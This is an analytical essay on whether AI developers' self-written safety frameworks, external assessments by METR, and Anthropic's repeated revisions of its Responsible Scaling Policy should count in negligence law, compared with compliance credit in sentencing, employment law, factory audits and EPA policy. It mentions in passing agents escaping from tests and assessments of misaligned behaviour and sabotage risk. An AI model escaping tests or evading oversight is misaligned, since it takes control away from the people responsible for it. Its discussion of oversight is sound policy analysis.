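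METR has more freedom at Anthropic, but its first major assessment there shows how little evidence the public may get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced in October.

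In a lawsuit, a judge wouldn't have to accept those redactions. The plaintiff could demand the full evidence from Anthropic or subpoena METR, and courts often let lawyers see trade secrets while keeping them from the public. Policymakers and customers have to trust METR's summary.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these might have to step aside from an audit.

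The objection about authority is right. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. If METR thinks a release is dangerous, it can do no more than publish a warning. The objection about independence is harder to assess. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so its finances could probably withstand a dispute with one developer. But it can't do this kind of work without access that the developers control.

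For a company defending a lawsuit, even an imperfect outside review is better evidence than the company's opinion of its own tests. The review's value would depend on what the reviewers saw. A jury should give much more weight to a review by six people who had worked alongside the risk team than to one based on a single document that the company wrote.

### Why the companies limit access

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work, mainly because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It shares this information with evaluators instead, but each evaluator is another place from which it could leak. The evaluator METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later someone systematically probed its public systems.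 METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. In its policy, Anthropic similarly describes external review as an experiment without established organisations or procedures.

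A more serious problem is that the tests themselves are immature. METR wrote of its November assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. A plaintiff who claims that a company should have run a better test has to show that one existed. When the leading evaluators can't agree on what the results mean, the company can reasonably argue that no better test was available.

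These reasons justify some limits better than others. The risk of leaks is a good reason to redact a model's architecture and vet assessors. It is a weaker reason to restrict whom assessors can talk to, since OpenAI already lets them see unreleased models. The lack of standards explains why a first project might be short, but not why the company should control what employees can tell an assessor. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a protection against blind spots, and Von Arx wants interviews with employees for the same reason.

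Lawyers have another reason to keep assessors out of Slack. A company can lose legal privilege over advice it shows to an outsider, and OpenAI is defending dozens of lawsuits in which its staff's messages may become evidence. Anthropic dealt with this by making privileged material one of the categories it can redact from METR's reports. OpenAI could also keep conversations with its lawyers in separate channels and let assessors read the rest. But the rest would include messages that plaintiffs are still trying to obtain, and the assessors might describe them in public.

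## What happens when companies set and change their own standards?

A company that writes its own safety standard can keep every promise in it while taking very little care. It can also change a promise before it becomes expensive to keep, which is usually lawful if done openly. These choices have legal effects because courts treat a company's rules as evidence of which precautions are feasible and an industry's common practices as evidence of what is reasonable.

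### How a promise can become empty

Suppose a developer's best model scores 40% on a test of hacking ability, and the developer promises to add strong safeguards to any model that passes a threshold. If it sets the threshold at 99%, it may release several dangerous models before it has to act. If it promises "adequate" safeguards for models that "significantly" help hackers, it can decide later what both words mean. It could also set a sensible threshold of 60%, then raise it to 80% when a new model scores 58%. Or it could keep the threshold at 60% but exempt itself whenever a competitor releases a similar model without safeguards.

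In each case the developer could publish its real test results and truthfully report that it had followed its framework. The FTC would struggle to find a false statement, and California would struggle to show a breach of SB 53. An injured person could still sue for negligence.

Each choice could also be honest, though outsiders usually can't tell whether it is. The danger may really begin at 99%, or the old test may have turned out to measure the wrong thing.

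Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 after finding some of the policy's future requirements very hard to meet alone. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could have defined the missing safeguards "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve". It wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, so it changed the promise instead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

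Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions. The early versions consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

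Anthropic's pledge was always weaker than it sounded, because the company defined the second and third safety levels in detail but left the fourth and later ones largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it understood the risks better.

Anthropic's framework also let it loosen its restrictions in response to competitors. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which appeared in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then press the US government to act. GovAI's analysts think many readers believed the pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Under consumer-protection law, small print doesn't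 necessarily cure a misleading headline, so a company that makes a bold promise should put the exceptions next to it.

The main revisions went in both directions:

| Version | What Anthropic loosened or removed | What it tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of every three; models able to copy themselves and adapt no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically | A threshold for AI research; internal reports on capabilities and safeguards |
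| 2.1 (March 2025) | The promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security against theft by sophisticated insiders | Nothing of note |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The pause pledge; the lower of two thresholds for AI research | Risk Reports, a safety roadmap, and external review in some cases |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Nothing of note | The company's trust could demand external reviews and had to approve the reviewers |
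| 3.4 (July 2026) | A research threshold that was easier to reach; the rule that all regular-clearance staff see unredacted Risk Reports | A duty to disclose each redaction in general terms |

There were good reasons for some of the loosening. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and publicly reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It then doubled the interval between rounds. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its staff to rush, and that explanation, along with its openness about the lapse, makes the change look less like an excuse for lateness.

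Anthropic's change to its insider-theft requirement is harder to judge from outside. The company put its third-level safeguards into effect in May 2025, the same month it stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users finding a way around the safeguards. A plaintiff injured after an insider stole a model would point to the timing.

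### Why the pledge went, and what replaced it

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Its other reasons were practical. It had expected its thresholds to be clear lines, but its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge and no one could show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory trials were so slow that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. According to the research organisation RAND, the security needed to keep the most capable governments from stealing a model was also "currently not possible".

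In version 3.0, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced the Risk Reports and a roadmap of public goals, on which it grades itself.

Some of those goals were easy to reach. By 2 April, less than six weeks after the rewrite took effect, Anthropic had met a goal to launch ambitious security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. A harder goal was to build an internal method for defeating its own biological-weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the work in October 2026, almost three months early.

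About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers don't assess whether its decisions were sound, so a review that found no violations would show a jury that the company did what it promised, but not whether it had promised enough.

GovAI's analysts disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, at the risk of falling behind; keep the pledge but use the exception, which would have encouraged it to understate the risk its models added; or drop the pledge and explain why, which they thought was best. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards.

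The critics also have a strong case. Without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a worrying Risk Report will attract much less attention than breaking a promise. People who relied on the old pledge also have less reason to trust the new ones. GovAI's analysts accept much of this, and add that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of capability. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since done some of that, outlining possible federal legislation in November 2026.

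Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, and it doesn't defend setting its own standards as an ideal.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is correcting a standard or weakening it. Until February 2026, a model reached the lower of the company's two research thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have had to identify the main risks from misaligned behaviour and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

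On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. But it wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 and kept only the higher one.

The timing is awkward, but Anthropic has continued some of the work. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for its most capable future models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 along with that assessment. The new Risk Reports cover similar topics. However, Anthropic no longer has a duty to show, at the lower threshold, that the risks are acceptable.

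The remaining threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the pace of progress and gives an example. If computing power and better algorithms together normally improve AI ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

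That was the more natural reading of the original words, but it sets a standard that is much harder to meet. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates very roughly that AI would have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double overall progress. Better ideas are only one source of progress, testing them takes computing power, and each new idea is harder to find than the last.

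Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July. Under version 3.1, AI progress met the numerical part of the threshold if its pace was double what it would have been without AI's help. Under version 3.4, the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Suppose that earlier record was 10 units a year. Other sources of progress then slow, so the pace would fall to 5 without AI's help but stays at 10 with it. That pace meets the numerical test in version 3.1, but version 3.4 requires a pace of 20.

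Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace wouldn't show. That explanation makes sense, but the change came a week before the cut-off date for its August Risk Report, in which Anthropic told the public that it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

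Four days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold under the harder definition, just before a share sale. This counts against the most cynical account, in which a company keeps raising the threshold indefinitely.

The declaration required less than readers of the early policy might have expected. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to work such as keeping and analysing comprehensive records of its AI development, testing its models' behaviour and publishing externally reviewed Risk Reports, but it doesn't automatically require a pause. There is also some doubt about whether the declaration triggers the external review. The detailed rules require a review for a heavily redacted report that covers a model past the threshold, whereas Anthropic based its declaration, as quoted by Zinner, on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

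In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, making it harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model now has to be able to replace a scarce world-class specialist, whereas before it only had to help a team significantly. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas before the harm had to be far greater.

### Promises that depend on competitors

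Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on what other developers do:

- If it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
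- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover, but that doesn't commit it to pausing. It also decides whether its evidence about competitors is clear or strong enough, and expects that it often won't know.

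Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI applies its full safeguards by default but may lower them if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy worked similarly before February.

OpenAI's version gives outsiders more to check, since the company has to announce any change. But OpenAI need only stay more protective than its weakest competitor. If its safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that stops 60%, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective. It would also have to conclude that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, but that might not be difficult, because criminals who can already use the rival's model may gain little from OpenAI's. If several companies had the same clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. With GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI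 held the model back while it strengthened the safeguards.

A company that used such a clause would struggle to defend itself before a jury. Its announcement would show that it had thought stronger safeguards appropriate, could provide them and removed them because of a competitor. It might do better on causation, by arguing that the attacker would otherwise have used the rival's model and caused the same harm. A court might be unsympathetic to that argument if the company's own model did the damage, and the company would need evidence that the rival's model was as useful to the attacker.

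### When publishing a framework is informative

Economists use signalling models to work out when an action reveals something outsiders can't observe directly. An action does this only if it is worthwhile for one kind of company and not for the other.

Suppose that publishing a framework is worth 20 to a company in sales, recruitment and goodwill from regulators. Publishing costs a careful company 10, because it already does most of the work, and a careless company 12, because it has to do some extra work to look respectable. The careful company gains 10 and the careless one gains 8, so both publish, and an outsider can't tell from the fact of publication which kind of company wrote a framework.

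Now suppose that enforcement raises the careless company's expected cost to 25, because it may have to pay penalties or damages for ignoring its framework. It would lose 5 by publishing, so it doesn't. The careful company still gains 10. Publication now identifies the careful company, and it will do so whenever

cost to a careful company < benefit < cost to a careless company

The penalties may have to be large, because the careless company's cost must rise by more than 8 units to exceed the benefit. If each unit is $1 million and regulators catch one careless company in ten, the penalty has to exceed $80 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so lawsuits and lost customers would have to make up most of the difference.

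The model's biggest omission is that some frameworks are less demanding than others. A careless company can write an easy one, which might reduce its expected cost under the same enforcement to only 14, so it would publish after all. Strict enforcement of self-written rules can therefore lead companies to write weaker rules. Researchers who study symbolic compliance have described companies in other fields adopting procedures that change little.

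Enforcement can also discourage careful developers from publishing. If plaintiffs use a careful developer's candid findings against it, or regulators punish honest mistakes, its cost of publishing may also rise above 20, and it would then stop publishing voluntarily or disclose less. The benefit of publishing will also fall once every developer has a framework, because customers will give frameworks less attention. Large developers covered by SB 53 have to publish whatever the cost, so only the content of their frameworks and their compliance records can be informative.

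A framework can be useful even if outsiders learn nothing from it. Anthropic says it built better filters against biological weapons because its policy required staff to treat the filters as a condition of release. The model holds a company's carefulness fixed, so it does not capture this effect.

GovAI's analysts argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026, as Eadicicco reported, though its policy no longer contained the old pledge. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so it had not added the pause to the policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent voluntary steps as ones "we hope to formalize over time". Until the pause is formalized, Anthropic can end it at any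 time without breaking a promise in its policy.

### How weaker promises can weaken the law

AI companies create the custom that a court would consider in a negligence case. Suppose four of five developers hold back a release until outsiders have tested the model. A plaintiff injured by the fifth company's model can tell the jury that the other four took this precaution. If three of the four then stop doing so, the plaintiff loses that argument, even though the fifth company's model is no safer and the test costs no more.

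This can happen without the companies conspiring. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and GovAI's analysts worry that others will cite its February rewrite as a reason to weaken theirs, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Each could honestly say it was following its competitors. Legislators also draw on existing practice when they write laws, as they did with SB 53, so weaker frameworks could influence statutes as well as jury verdicts.

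Courts can find a whole industry careless, as the Second Circuit did in *The T.J. Hooper*. In Hand's formula, the true cost of a precaution and the true risk don't change because companies stop taking it. But with no competitor to use as an example, the plaintiff needs experts to prove that the precaution was practical and would have worked. That makes the suit more expensive and riskier to bring, which lowers the settlement the company has to offer.

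Anthropic keeps every earlier version of its safety policy online, with marked-up comparisons for most revisions. Under the reasoning in *Dillenbeck*, a jury could treat an abandoned safeguard as evidence that the company once judged it feasible. That evidence is strongest for precautions the company actually took, and much weaker for the pause pledge and the highest security levels, because Anthropic had never carried them out and can say it learned that they were unrealistic. Juries also judge care by the circumstances at the time of the release, so an old promise will count for less each year.

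Companies can raise industry custom by copying one another, just as they can lower it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Anthropic's promise to try to match better safeguards that it could adopt at similar cost could have the same effect. This helps plaintiffs, because each company that adopts a precaution makes it harder for the others to call it impractical.

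### The case for standards that can change

A fixed standard would also have dangers, because AI tests go out of date within months. A company that had to keep running the tests it named in 2023 would waste time on questions that every current model answers easily. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because tests chosen that way could miss new risks. If courts punished every revision, companies would promise less to begin with, the result Indiana's Supreme Court wanted to avoid in *Wright*.

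This argument justifies changes to methods better than changes to how much risk a company will accept. A company can replace a saturated test with a harder one and keep its original promise, but removing the duty to keep risks acceptable changes that promise and needs a better reason than progress in testing. Anthropic did give another reason, its competitors' behaviour, but that is a claim about strategy, which a jury can assess as well as the company can.

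Loosening a threshold is more convincing when the developer does it before knowing how its next model performs, because it then has less opportunity to adjust the standard to the result. A developer could go further and apply a loosened threshold only to models it had not yet started testing. Anthropic's policy contains no such rule. Anthropic revised a threshold on 8 July 2026 and reported against it in August for models it already had.

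## What happened in other fields when companies got legal credit for compliance programmes?

For more than thirty years, American law has given companies credit for compliance programmes, mainly in criminal sentencing and employment cases. There is little evidence that the credit made companies behave better. Judges and business customers often accepted policies or certificates as proof of good conduct, which gave companies a reason to produce them. Conduct improved more reliably when someone independent of the company measured it.

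### A discount that eleven companies earned

In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, introduced a discount on fines for convicted companies that had an effective compliance programme. The court starts with a base fine, generally the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and an amount from a table. It then scores the company's culpability, starting at five points and subtracting three for an effective programme. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else affects the score, the discount lowers the recommended fine from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

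To earn legal credit for a compliance programme under the US Sentencing Guidelines, a company must have used due diligence to prevent and detect crime. The requirements include board oversight, training and periodic risk assessments. A crime doesn't by itself prove that the programme was ineffective, since otherwise no convicted company could qualify. An AI developer could similarly argue that one accident doesn't prove its safety framework was bad.

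Hardly any companies have earned the discount. According to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations in the thirty fiscal years to 2021, and only 11 received it. Courts applied the fine rules that include the discount to only 2,421 of those organisations, partly because the rules exclude most environmental crimes. About one in 220 of that smaller group received the discount.

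Few companies earned the discount, mainly because about 90% of the offenders had no compliance programme at all. Only 398 had a programme of any kind, and most of those evidently didn't earn the discount either. Even among the 11 companies that did, seven had their scores raised because managers had taken part in the crime or tolerated it, and none had reported the crime to the authorities.

These figures don't show whether compliance programmes work, because companies with good programmes may never reach sentencing. A good programme may prevent the crime. If it doesn't, prosecutors may still decide not to charge the company, because the Justice Department has told them since 1999 to take compliance programmes into account. Grilli and colleagues think it fair to infer that the authorities use other remedies against companies with effective programmes, such as civil penalties or deferred prosecution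 agreements.

The Commission suggests that the lack of a compliance programme may contribute to a company's prosecution. To test that, researchers would need to compare the offenders with similar companies that were not prosecuted. About 70% of the offenders had fewer than 50 employees, and businesses that small seldom have a formal programme, whether or not they break the law.

Companies probably get most of their credit for compliance programmes from prosecutors, out of public view. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should ask whether a programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and whether it works in practice. An AI developer's published framework would mostly help to show that its programme is well designed. The developer would need internal records and test results to show that it applies the programme in good faith and that the programme works.

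### How employers shaped discrimination law

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't specify what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers responded by creating antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that these measures changed how judges understood the law, a process she called legal endogeneity.

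The process starts with a vague law. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend procedures that look like compliance, and employers copy one another until these become standard. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyers cite the procedures as evidence of fairness. Judges, many of whom have run organisations or represented them as lawyers, find this argument natural. Other employers then learn from the rulings that having the procedure is enough, whether or not it prevents discrimination.

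*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It counted a judge as deferring only if the judge treated a procedure as evidence of fair treatment without seriously examining whether it was adequate.

In one case, a hospital dismissed a man in what it called a reduction in force, although he was the only person to lose his job. The personnel director had told him that using the grievance procedure would be "useless", but the appeals court still counted his failure to use it in the hospital's favour. By contrast, when a power company said its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman, the judge checked how the company applied the rule. The company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and the woman won.

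Judges deferred more often over time. In the trial courts, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives.

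*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to measure how deference was related to who won. It controlled for the type of case, the judge's politics and other factors, and found that each procedure a judge accepted unexamined cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, which would reduce an even chance to one in four. A procedure that the judge had examined and found adequate cut the odds only slightly more.

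A judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the grievance procedure just to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't rule this out. They doubt that it explains everything, partly because the link was strongest among liberal judges, who were otherwise more sympathetic to employees. The link was also just as strong when employers asked the judge to end a case before trial, when judges must draw inferences in the employee's favour.

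In 1998 the US Supreme Court made part of this practice a formal defence. If a supervisor's harassment hasn't led to something like dismissal or demotion, the employer can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. The Court didn't say that a policy alone was enough. But in 2002 a federal appeals court ruled for a Tennessee state agency that had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee hadn't used and a two-hour training session.

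Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that legal credit for compliance programmes protects the wrong companies. The outward signs of a good programme are easy to copy, and courts struggle to judge after the fact whether the programme worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy legal protection without changing its conduct. Honest companies must buy the same programme to avoid looking careless, even if they already have better ways to prevent violations.

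Krawiec found only three large studies of whether compliance programmes like those recommended in the sentencing guidelines deter lawbreaking, and none found that they did. One compared companies' programmes with their workplace safety violations. The programmes had no overall effect on violations, but companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeat violations. The researchers speculated that some companies were using the programmes as cover. Companies with bad records may also have responded by adopting more elaborate programmes. The studies are more than twenty years old, so they are better evidence that courts rewarded programmes without knowing whether they worked than that today's programmes fail.

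AI law may be at an early stage of the process Edelman described, since companies invented safety frameworks before California wrote them into SB 53. Judges in AI cases will also have to assess things they can't easily observe, such as whether a developer's staff took a warning seriously. The danger of deference is greatest when a developer asks a judge to end the case before a jury hears it.

### A certificate three weeks before a fire

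On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind locked exits. Three weeks earlier the Italian company RINA had issued the factory an SA8000 certificate, which is supposed to show that a workplace meets international standards on safety and working conditions.

*Factory cleared for safety before deaths* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that two inspectors had visited the factory that August. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, said they worked for a RINA subcontractor. A man who had worked at the factory for five years told the group that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days auditors came.

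People have disputed the cause of the fire. In Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*, a former head of the local industrial association blamed sabotage, while a labour campaigner said the factory had sealed its exits and windows. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire over an extortion demand. The verdict doesn't excuse the audit, because a factory needs working exits however a fire starts.

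After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the certificate as proof that they had run the factory properly, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. The certificate may also have done harm before the fire. An article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* argues that once the factory was certified, neither the owners nor their main customer, the German retailer KiK, had an incentive to make it safer. This is hard to prove for one factory, but a buyer has less reason to send its own inspectors to a factory that is already certified.

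*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the same person had audited the factory before or when the team had less training. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from other factories, so the study can't prove that payment caused the whole difference.

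*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) gives stronger evidence, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required industrial plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this system for a randomly selected group of plants. The regulator assigned these plants' auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

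Under the old system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from ending auditors' financial dependence on the plants and how much from checking their work.

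AI developers have similar power over their assessors, though it comes mainly from controlling access, not from paying fees. An assessor that publishes harsh findings may worry that it won't be invited back, much as a factory auditor worries about losing a client. No regulator assigns assessors to AI developers at random or sends a second team to repeat the assessors' tests.

### What French courts require beyond a plan

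Under France's duty-of-vigilance law, judges can review whether a company's vigilance plan is adequate, so merely having one earns no legal credit. The law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Anyone with a legitimate interest can send a company formal notice to comply and, if it hasn't done so within three months, ask a court to order compliance. People who are harmed can seek compensation, but they must prove that the plan's inadequacy caused the harm.

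The clearest ruling so far concerns La Poste, the French postal group. A union sued it over its treatment of risks to workers, including undocumented workers at subcontractors. La Poste had published a plan, but in December 2023 a Paris court found it inadequate because its map of risks was too general to show which dangers were most serious or what to do about them first. The court ordered La Poste to rank its risks, assess its subcontractors according to that ranking, consult unions about a system for reporting problems and publish a real method for monitoring whether its measures worked. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in June 2025.

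The courts still left La Poste a lot of discretion. The union had also asked for particular measures to protect workers, but the judges declined to choose measures for the company. The judges reviewed whether the plan connected specific risks to specific responses, and whether the company could tell if those responses were working.

A court that reviewed AI frameworks in this way could reject one that left its key terms undefined. SB 53 doesn't clearly give California's courts that power, because it sets no minimum standard for a framework.

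French procedure has also kept some disputes from reaching that kind of review. In 2023 a Paris judge dismissed a case about TotalEnergies' oil projects in Uganda and Tanzania, more than three years after campaigners sued. The judge held that their claims had changed too much since they gave the company formal notice. Even a successful case, like the one against La Poste, shows only that a company had to write a better plan, not how many workers were safer afterwards.

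The European Union adopted a similar law in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, and has since weakened it. The original version covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover. After amendments in February 2026, it covers only those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Companies don't have to comply until July 2029, and regulators will be able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

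The amendments also removed an EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue for compensation, so their rights will depend on each country's law. The 2024 text had specified that a company could still be liable after using independent auditors to check its suppliers. That was sensible after Ali Enterprises, because it was meant to prevent a certificate from being treated as a defence.

The directive will apply to American AI developers that earn more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, regardless of how many people they employ. It mainly covers human rights and environmental harm in a company's own operations and supply chain. A developer might have to examine conditions among the contractors who label its training data or in the factories that make its chips. The directive doesn't generally cover what customers do with a finished product, so it would add little in a case about a chatbot user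 or a cyberattack.

### When credit improved conduct

The US Environmental Protection Agency has had more success with a different kind of credit. Since 1995 it has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Under the current policy, a company generally has 21 days to report a violation and 60 days to correct it. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that voluntarily reported violations with similar ones that didn't, and found that those that reported went on to have better compliance and environmental records. Managers who volunteer a violation may already have been planning to improve, so the policy may not explain the whole difference.

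To get credit from the EPA, a company has to admit a particular violation and correct it. This is hard to fake because an inspector can check whether the company did so. A harassment policy, by contrast, is easy to write, and the Sixth Circuit accepted one without asking whether it had reduced harassment.

Employment programmes show a similar difference. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who found that diversity training and networking programmes did little to increase the number of women and minorities in management. Employers made more progress when agreements with the government set goals and deadlines for hiring and promotion and held them accountable for the results.

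By this standard, AI companies should get more credit for acting on test results than for publishing a framework. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra was costly and is hard to dismiss as mere paperwork. Anthropic's disclosure of the gap in its biological-weapons classifiers resembles the admissions the EPA rewards, but Anthropic published it about four months after the gap ended. If that was its first report of the problem, it would probably have missed a 21-day deadline like the EPA's.

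The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. A second inspector in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with the legal limit. A second assessor can rerun a developer's test of hacking ability and catch a misreported score, but even an accurate score may be a poor guide to what the model will do outside the test.

Researchers also have much less data on AI companies. The factory study drew on thousands of audits, whereas only about a dozen companies publish frontier safety frameworks, and the catastrophes those frameworks are meant to prevent are rare or haven't happened. Researchers therefore couldn't study frameworks and disasters the way they studied workplace safety violations. They could more realistically compare smaller failures, such as agents escaping from tests, but companies define and discover most of those incidents themselves.

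In other ways the comparison may be too harsh on AI companies. A factory owner knows that the fire exit is locked, and an honest inspector can find out by trying the door. An AI developer often doesn't know what its model can do until it runs the tests, so even a company that started testing mainly for appearances may learn something it has to act on, which it wouldn't learn from an ethics code that nobody reads.

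## Should meeting a safety standard protect AI companies from lawsuits?

In an ordinary negligence suit, a developer can offer evidence that it met a safety standard, but the jury can still find it negligent. Some legislators and researchers want compliance to give developers more protection. As of early December 2026, no American law appears to protect frontier developers that meet a safety standard from suits by injured people, and the state bills that would have created such protection seem to have stalled.

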